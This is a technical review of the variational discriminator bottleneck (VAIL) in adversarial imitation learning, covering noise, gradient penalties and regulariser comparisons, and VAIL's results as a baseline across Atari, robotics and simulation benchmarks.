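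The effects of noise and gradient penalties also depend on the input's units. A slope of 2 per metre is 0.02 per centimetre, so converting a position from metres to centimetres makes the squared slope 10,000 times smaller. A fixed amount of noise also has a different effect after the conversion. The information limit is unaffected in principle, because the encoder can rescale the input.

An encoder can satisfy its information limit and still jump from one code to another over a short stretch of inputs. A gradient penalty would discourage that jump by penalizing the slope there. Peng and colleagues call the two methods complementary because the VDB helps prevent vanishing gradients and the penalty limits exploding ones. When they combined the methods, they computed the penalty's gradient through the encoder, including its random sampling.

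### How a network can undo hidden noise

A network can counteract noise of a fixed size on a hidden layer by making the hidden values larger. If it multiplies them by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100, the same signal reaches the output with a hundredth of the noise.

The next table shows this for a one-number code whose mean is +m for the expert and −m for the agent, with noise that has a spread of 1. The figures come from the earlier Gaussian formulas.

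| m | Best accuracy | KL to the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.5 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 50 |

Without an information penalty, larger values of m reduce GAIL's loss because they improve accuracy. The KL term penalises this growth. Spectral normalisation limits this kind of amplification, so it should also make hidden noise harder to undo.

Peng and colleagues say that adding noise to the inputs or a hidden layer works less well than the bottleneck because the network can learn to make the noise negligible. In a hidden layer, it can do this by scaling up the activations before the noise is added. It can't rescale its raw inputs this way, but it can average over many of them. If all 12,288 numbers in a small colour image carried the same difference between expert and agent, averaging them would make independent noise about 111 times smaller.

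### Image generation with the bottleneck

Peng and colleagues also tested the VDB in image generators. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using features from a trained image classifier. A lower score means the two sets are more alike.

All methods used the same base model. The next table gives their scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Training ran for 750,000 iterations, and the VDB had an information limit of 0.1 nats.

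| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 63.6 |
| Instance noise | 30.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 23.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 22.6 |
| WGAN-GP | 19.9 |
| VDB with gradient penalty | 18.1 |

WGAN-GP combines a gradient penalty with a different loss, based on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this distance decreases as non-overlapping distributions move closer together.

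Adding the VDB to a gradient penalty lowered the score by 20%, from 22.6 to 18.1. The combination beat WGAN-GP by only 1.8 points. Peng and colleagues tuned the information limit but kept the other settings from earlier work, which may have favoured their method slightly. They give no numerical score for the VDB alone, but report that its training stayed stable while the plain GAN and instance noise tended to diverge.

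"Instance noise" in this test means noise on the discriminator's last layer of features, just before the classifier. The network could therefore undo the noise by scaling up those features. The result supports adding an information limit when noise is applied to hidden features, but it provides little evidence about noise applied to pixels.

The VDB made almost no difference on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. At 128 by 128 pixels, the plain GAN scored 7.64, the gradient penalty 7.76, and the VDB with a gradient penalty 7.25. Peng and colleagues suggest that the architecture was already well tuned for this dataset, since even the plain GAN trained without trouble.

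Peng and colleagues also trained the combined method on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using one graphics card and batches of eight images, whereas earlier systems had used several cards and larger batches. This shows that the method can run at that resolution, but they report no scores for competing methods. When they combined the VDB with spectral normalisation, training tended to diverge.

Because a policy learns from reward values alone, better images are only indirect evidence that a regulariser would give it a better reward.

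### A comparison of seven regularisers

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter. They used ten tasks, each combining an environment with a source of demonstrations. Five were simulated walking or running tasks, and in the other five a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

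They compared these regularisers, along with no regulariser at all:

- Spectral normalisation.
- A gradient penalty, applied at random points between expert and agent samples.
- Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden values to zero during training.
- Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero.
- Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of expert and agent samples.
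- PUGAIL, a loss that treats some of the agent's data as expert-like.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the discriminator for outputs near 0.5.

Neither the VDB nor Gaussian instance noise was among them. Dropout is the most similar to the VDB, because it also adds randomness inside the network. Scaling up the hidden values does not undo dropout, since a value set to zero stays zero when scaled.

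Orsini and colleagues drew the other settings at random and judged each regulariser by its 95th-percentile score, which is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 13 random configurations. The score averaged performance throughout training, so it also favoured methods that learned quickly.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and about equal. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier work on adversarial imitation. PUGAIL, the entropy bonus and training without a regulariser did worse than these four.

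On the four easiest tasks, all involving walking or running, regularisers gave little or no improvement. They mattered more on the humanoid and robot hand tasks, and especially when the demonstrations came from people. PUGAIL did better than spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

An earlier study, using one configuration of settings, had concluded that off-policy imitation, which reuses old experience, needs a gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues searched more widely and got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on all the environments the two studies shared. The VDB's motion-capture comparison, where a gradient penalty came second to the bottleneck on most skills, could also be sensitive to its settings.

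### A slow discriminator may need less regularisation

The ranking also depended on the discriminator's learning rate. With PUGAIL, the entropy bonus or no regulariser, performance improved considerably when this rate was low. The best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other regularisers were much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate.

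PUGAIL and the entropy bonus change only the discriminator's loss, while the other regularisers also affect the inside of the network. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing inside the network does. This may be because a discriminator that learns slowly gets less far in separating expert from agent before the policy changes again.

This suggests that the VDB experiments needed another control, plain GAIL with a slower discriminator. Peng and colleagues report no such run, so some of VAIL's advantage might have come from the baseline's discriminator learning too quickly. For the humanoid, they used a discriminator step size of 0.00001, four times the policy's. The step sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum and Orsini and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts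 the size of each step.

Orsini and colleagues also found that a regulariser's effect could depend strongly on whether they rescaled the discriminator's inputs. This was clear in their Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. We would expect this from a gradient penalty, because its strength depends on the input's units.

### What adversarial motion priors use instead

*AMP* (2021), which shares its first author, Xue Bin Peng, with the VDB paper, introduced adversarial motion priors. These let a simulated character carry out a task, such as walking to a target, in the style of recorded movements without having to follow a particular clip. The character receives one reward for the task and another for the style. The style reward comes from a discriminator that takes pairs of consecutive states as input.

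AMP's method has no information bottleneck. To reduce saturation, it replaces the usual log loss with a squared one. The discriminator outputs an unrestricted score and learns to give 1 to recorded movements and −1 to the character's. The style reward is

```
r = max( 0,  1 − 0.25·(score − 1)² )
```

A score of −1 gives a reward of 0, a score of −0.9 gives about 0.10, and a score of 1 gives 1. Just above −1, the reward rises about as fast as the score. GAIL's reward hardly rises when D is near zero, so AMP better preserves small differences between poor attempts.

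Even with the squared loss, the best possible discriminator gives every attempt a reward of zero if the character's movements don't overlap with the recordings. Its score is (p_E − p_A)/(p_E + p_A), which is −1 wherever the expert never goes, and a score of −1 earns no reward.

AMP uses a gradient penalty for a different reason. A discriminator may slope steeply at the recorded movements, which can make a generator overshoot them and oscillate around them. The penalty pushes that slope towards zero. According to *AMP*, the penalty was crucial for stable training.

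This explanation comes from GANs, but a steep slope could also hurt a policy by giving very different rewards to almost identical movements.

AMP also restricts the discriminator's input by hand. The discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet, but nothing specific to the task. This differs from the VDB's restriction because the researchers decide what to remove.

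The change of method doesn't show that a bottleneck would have worked worse in AMP, because the loss, the discriminator's input and the task also changed. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, kept AMP's loss and gradient penalty for a simulated four-legged robot. They say the penalty is also meant to prevent overfitting to the recordings, which in their study contained less than two seconds of a dog's movement.

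The term "gradient penalty" covers several different calculations:

| Source | What the penalty measures | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Slope of the log-odds, with weights | Expert and agent data |
| Peng and colleagues | Slope of D | Expert data |
| *AMP* | Slope of the unrestricted score | Recorded movements |
| Orsini and colleagues | Slope of the log-odds | Random points between expert and agent data |

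These differences matter when the discriminator is saturated. The slope of D is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by D(1 − D), as in the saliency maps. If D is 0.9999 on the expert's data, the squared slope of D is about a hundred million times smaller than that of the log-odds, so the penalty in Peng and colleagues' formula almost disappears there even if the log-odds are steep. AMP's score has no such factor, so its penalty does not shrink in this way.

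### Retraining the discriminator while the policy waits

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a motion-prior discriminator can become perfect. They trained a humanoid to walk with AMP, then paused the policy at several stages and trained only the discriminator. These tests used the ordinary log loss instead of AMP's squared loss.

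In one test, Diwan and colleagues continued training the existing discriminator after the policy had seen 2, 5 or 10 million samples. The rewards for repeated attempts by the unchanged policy varied widely, though less so at later stages. The researchers take this variation as a sign of a poor reward. But a good reward should also differ between better and worse attempts, so the variation alone doesn't prove the reward was misleading.

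In another test, they retrained the discriminator against policies that had seen 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples. Its accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its slope quickly fell towards zero. Its outputs for the policy's movements also fell to zero, so a policy trained on those outputs would have received almost no guidance. This reproduces, in an imitation task, Arjovsky and Bottou's result for image generators.

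An information limit would have prevented perfect accuracy on noisy codes, however long the retraining lasted. At 0.5 nats, the ceiling calculated earlier is about 95%. NEAR's main experiments used a gradient penalty with a weight of 5. If the retraining kept that penalty, it was too weak to stop the discriminator from becoming perfect.

However, AMP does train successful policies. Diwan and colleagues suggest that its discriminator may never become perfect during normal training because its inputs keep changing, but they leave this as an open question. In another test, they disturbed the expert's movements by increasing amounts. The discriminator's average output fell as the disturbance grew, so it measured distance from the expert to some extent, but individual outputs varied a lot.

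Their own method, NEAR, avoids the problem by not using a discriminator. Before policy training starts, a network learns how close a movement is to the recordings at 50 levels of noise. The policy first trains with a reward based on heavy noise, which can guide it while it is still far from the expert. The reward switches to less noise as the policy improves and back again if the policy gets worse. Like the VDB, NEAR adapts the noise to the policy's progress, but each of its reward functions stays fixed.

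The fixed rewards did not consistently produce better imitation. AMP had a lower average pose error than NEAR on four of six movements, NEAR did better on running, and the two tied on walking.

### Low accuracy without useful rewards

Reducing a discriminator's accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. The Klask discriminator described earlier had an accuracy of only 55–60% and a very narrow range of outputs. Sohm and colleagues stopped training it whenever its accuracy on the agent's data exceeded 75%, but this rule probably didn't cause the low accuracy.

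The agent still played poorly. In self-play, about 20% of episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning.

The discriminator seems to have made little use of the difference in speed. The agent commanded its maximum speed, five times the expert's limit, on 99.65% of steps, so speed alone would have distinguished the agent from the expert almost perfectly. The agent controls its speed, unlike the colour of a background, so a reward that gradually increased as the agent slowed down could have helped.

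These results come from one trained policy, and the narrow output range may not have caused its poor play. A tighter information limit probably would not have helped. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, compared with 0.693 for one that always outputs 0.5, so it had extracted only about 0.01 nats of information about whether a sample came from the expert or the agent. This is well below the 0.05 to 0.5 nats that Peng and colleagues allowed in their experiments.

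## VAIL in other researchers' benchmarks and in public software

Researchers other than Peng and colleagues have mostly used VAIL as a baseline for their own methods. In these comparisons, VAIL beat GAIL on six Atari games and did worse than GAIL on balancing and walking tasks, and both failed on a navigation task. None of the tests used a physical robot.

Researchers usually tune a baseline less than the method they are proposing. VAIL and GAIL are both baselines here, so comparing their scores is more informative than comparing VAIL's with the new method's. Different tasks also use different scales, so their scores can't be averaged into a single score.

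### Atari games learned from a single life

In *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020) trained agents to play Atari games from very little data. Each demonstration stopped when the expert lost its first life, after between 562 and 1,875 steps. The discriminators in GAIL and VAIL received the four most recent frames and the player's action.

For their main VAIL results, Yu and colleagues used an information limit of 0.2, the default in the public code they followed. They also tried 0.5, the limit from the humanoid experiments. The table gives average game scores over five random seeds. GIRIL is their own method.

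| Game | Random play | GAIL | VAIL, limit 0.2 | VAIL, limit 0.5 | GIRIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 152 | 228 | 549 | 427 | 993 | 734 |
| Beam Rider | 379 | 286 | 2,864 | 2,503 | 3,202 | 2,448 |
| Breakout | 1.3 | 1.3 | 36 | 27 | 427 | 346 |
| Q*bert | 160 | 8,737 | 10,862 | 54,247 | 42,706 | 13,442 |
| Seaquest | 76 | 0 | 313 | 1,747 | 2,022 | 1,899 |
| Kung Fu Master | 414 | 1,325 | 24,616 | 14,709 | 23,544 | 23,489 |

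VAIL with either limit beat GAIL on every game, while GAIL did no better than random play on three of them. This is good independent support for the method and agrees with the original video result, which also combined image inputs with a short demonstration.

Yu and colleagues credit the bottleneck for the improvement. But VAIL's discriminator also had an extra convolutional layer, and they did not test that discriminator without the information penalty.

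GAIL's discriminator may also have learned too quickly. Its learning rate was 0.001, a thousand times the rate that Orsini and colleagues found best for discriminators without a regulariser. Both studies used the Adam optimiser, though on different tasks. VAIL's discriminator had the same high rate, so the bottleneck may have helped by compensating for it. A lower learning rate for GAIL's discriminator might have closed some of the gap.

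Yu and colleagues describe VAIL's performance as similar under the two limits. VAIL beat the expert on two games under each limit, but its scores on individual games differ a lot. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplied the Q*bert score by five and cut the Kung Fu Master score by 40%, so the best limit for one game can be a poor choice for another.

GIRIL has no discriminator. It learns from the demonstration to predict the next frame, then rewards the agent for reaching frames it predicts badly. This encourages exploration, which can take the agent past the expert's score. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match that score, so GIRIL's lead doesn't necessarily mean VAIL imitated badly.

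GIRIL also benefited from a game-specific adjustment that VAIL didn't get. Yu and colleagues rescaled GIRIL's rewards on five games but not on Seaquest, where rescaling would have reduced its score from 2,022 to 732. Their main comparison kept VAIL's limit at 0.2 on every game, although a limit of 0.5 would have raised its Seaquest score from 313 to 1,747 and put it ahead of GIRIL on Q*bert.

More demonstrations did not reliably improve VAIL's scores. On Space Invaders, it scored 557 with one full-game demonstration, 4.4 with five and 90 with ten. GAIL scored exactly 190 in all three cases, which suggests that its policies had settled into the same fixed behaviour.

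### Two pendulums that GAIL could balance

The same paper also tested VAIL on two simpler tasks, where it did much worse than GAIL. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, and in the other, two pendulums joined end to end. It observed a short list of numbers instead of images. The information limit was 0.5. The results below are averages over five random seeds, although the paper lists the number of seeds as three where it first reports the one-demonstration scores.

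| Demonstrations | Single, GAIL | Single, VAIL | Double, GAIL | Double, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 613 | 114 | 1,409 | 725 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 79 | 8,635 | 343 |
| 10 | 988 | 80 | 8,842 | 715 |

The demonstrations scored 1,000 on the single pendulum and 9,355 on the double pendulum. GAIL came close to both scores once it had five demonstrations, but VAIL never did. Saturation can't have been a serious obstacle on these tasks, since GAIL solved them without a bottleneck.

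Yu and colleagues don't explain VAIL's failure. Balancing depends on small corrections, and a compressed code may blur the differences between them. The implementation could also be at fault, because VAIL's results barely changed with ten times as much data. One could test this by raising the information limit until the penalty had no effect. VAIL should then behave much like GAIL, and if it still failed, the limit would not be the cause.

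### A reward that discourages finishing

Shin, Kang and Hong (2019), in *Mature GAIL*, tested VAIL on a small grid of four rooms, which the agent saw as an image. The agent had to reach a key and then a car, and it lost a point for every step that didn't reach a goal. The best possible score was 1. The expert data contained about a million state-action pairs, so a lack of data would not explain poor results.

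GAIL scored −99.4 and VAIL −100.0. Shin and colleagues attribute these scores to the reward, which is positive at every step. Reaching the car presumably ends the episode, so an agent that finishes early collects less reward than it would by wandering around.

An information limit can make this worse. In the earlier two-point example, it kept the reward for every agent state at 0.13 or more. A hundred steps of aimless wandering would earn a total reward of at least 13, while a saturated discriminator would give almost none.

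Shin and colleagues shifted the reward so that it is zero when the discriminator is undecided. With D high for the expert, as elsewhere in this account, their formula becomes

```
r = −log(1.5 − D)
```

The reward is −0.41 at D = 0, zero at D = 0.5 and 0.69 at D = 1. The agent now has a reason to finish even when the discriminator is saturated, because each extra step adds a reward of −0.41. This works only if the agent can't end the episode by failing. In the driving simulator of Konstantinidis and colleagues, the vehicles learned to leave the track because the rewards were negative.

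The other change was an image encoder that Shin and colleagues trained by behavioural cloning, froze, and shared between the policy and the discriminator. The table shows the effect of adding a bottleneck to each version. The ± figures are the spreads Shin and colleagues report.

| Version | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −99.4 ± 0.8 | −100.0 ± 0.01 |
| Shifted reward | −31.2 ± 29.5 | −25.7 ± 28.3 |
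| Shifted reward and shared encoder | −6.6 ± 15.6 | −3.5 ± 12.0 |

Shifting the reward made by far the largest difference. Once the reward was shifted, the bottleneck raised the average slightly, but the spreads were several times larger than the gains. The bottleneck did seem to speed up learning in the full system, which first reached a score of −10 in less than a quarter of the training it needed without the bottleneck.

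The paper's description of its experiments omits the information limit and the number of training runs. The paper also wrongly states that VAIL maximises mutual information, which the bottleneck actually limits. If the code contains the same mistake, the results are not evidence about VAIL.

### Six simulated tasks in a 2026 comparison

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used VAIL as a baseline in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, on six tasks covering walking, navigation and handling objects, with four seeds per task. Xingrui Yu and Ivor Tsang worked on both this paper and the Atari study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

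The figures in the table come from *Locomotion on Hopper (test)* (2026) and *Locomotion on Walker2d (test)* (2026) on Wizwand, a website that collects published scores. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2d a two-legged one. DRAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, and FA-OPD is the method Wan and colleagues propose.

| Task | GAIL | VAIL | DRAIL | FA-OPD |
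|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,922 | 2,878 | 3,183 | 3,359 |
| Walker2d | 1,698 | 1,157 | 3,123 | 4,164 |

VAIL and GAIL had nearly the same return on Hopper, but VAIL's was about a third lower on Walker2d. For the other tasks, Wizwand's page on the paper by Peng and colleagues lists VAIL's success rates as 85% on Fetch-pick, 77% on Ant-goal, 64% on Maze2D and 57% on Hand-rotate. Wan and colleagues reported a success rate of around 91% for GAIL on Hand-rotate before they added noise, so VAIL seems to have done worse there too.

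The result was more favourable to VAIL on Fetch-pick, where a robot arm has to pick up an object and move it to a target. Wan and colleagues varied the starting and target positions more widely than the demonstrations did. As the variation increased, GAIL's success rate fell to zero. VAIL and DRAIL, the strongest baselines, roughly kept their performance at 1.25 times the original variation but dropped sharply at higher variation.

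This comes close to the missing test of a bottleneck with a spurious cue. If the positions vary evenly in two directions, 36% of objects start outside the area that the demonstrations cover at 1.25 times the original variation, and 80% do at 2.25 times. A discriminator can recognise these attempts as the agent's from the object's position alone, however well the arm moves. VAIL's results would fit a bottleneck that weakens such a cue when it appears in a minority of episodes but can't overcome it when it appears in most. Wan and colleagues did not examine what the discriminators relied on, so this explanation is untested.

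FA-OPD beat VAIL on most tasks, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the discriminator's effect. FA-OPD's teacher is a flow-matching model, a generative network trained to turn random noise into realistic data. The teacher rewards the policy and supplies an action the expert might have taken in each state the policy visits.

FA-OPD's discriminator compares how well a state-action pair fits the expert's data and the agent's, then divides the difference by a "temperature" of 0.1. Wan and colleagues introduce the temperature to keep the discriminator's output, D, away from 0 and 1, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies the difference by ten and so pushes D toward those extremes. A difference of 1 gives D = 0.99995, compared with 0.73 without the division. The method can still work because its reward is the log-odds, which keeps growing with the difference after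 D levels off.

### LocoMuJoCo and Unity's ML-Agents

*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for imitating walking and running with simulated robots and human bodies. It came with baseline algorithms, and an older page of its documentation, *Imitation Learning*, shows that VAIL was one of them. The example on that page sets up 13 tasks with three seeds each but gives no scores.

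Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt *LocoMuJoCo* for graphics processors. Their list of algorithms for the current version still includes GAIL and adversarial motion priors, but not VAIL. They don't explain the omission, and it isn't evidence that VAIL performed badly, since porting every older baseline would have taken work.

In *Exciting Action*, Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated human with 92 muscle-tendon units to walk and run. They observed that GAIL was the most reliable adversarial method when the data came from noisy motion capture without actions. They give no scores for this comparison, so it is weak evidence about VAIL's performance.

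*RILe* (2024) compares several imitation methods on seven LocoMuJoCo tasks but does not include VAIL. On walking with the Unitree H1 robot, plain GAIL scored 965 against the expert's 1,000, so a bottleneck could have added little. Walking with a simulated human body would be a better test of whether a bottleneck helps, because GAIL scored only 216 on it.

Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training characters in games and simulations, also includes VAIL. Its loss adds up the KL terms differently from that of Peng and colleagues, so a developer who copies their limit of 0.5 gets one twice as tight. The Atari scores show that a change of about this size can matter.

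Implementations also differ in the discriminator's input. Peng and colleagues gave it only states in the motion-capture tests, while the VAIL baseline in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) encodes both states and actions. Actions give the discriminator another way to tell the expert from the agent, but encoding them uses part of the same information limit.

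The LocoMuJoCo team has deployed a policy on a physical humanoid, the AgiBot X2 Ultra, which performed a 43-second whole-body movement. The policy learned by tracking a reference motion, so its success is not a test of VAIL.
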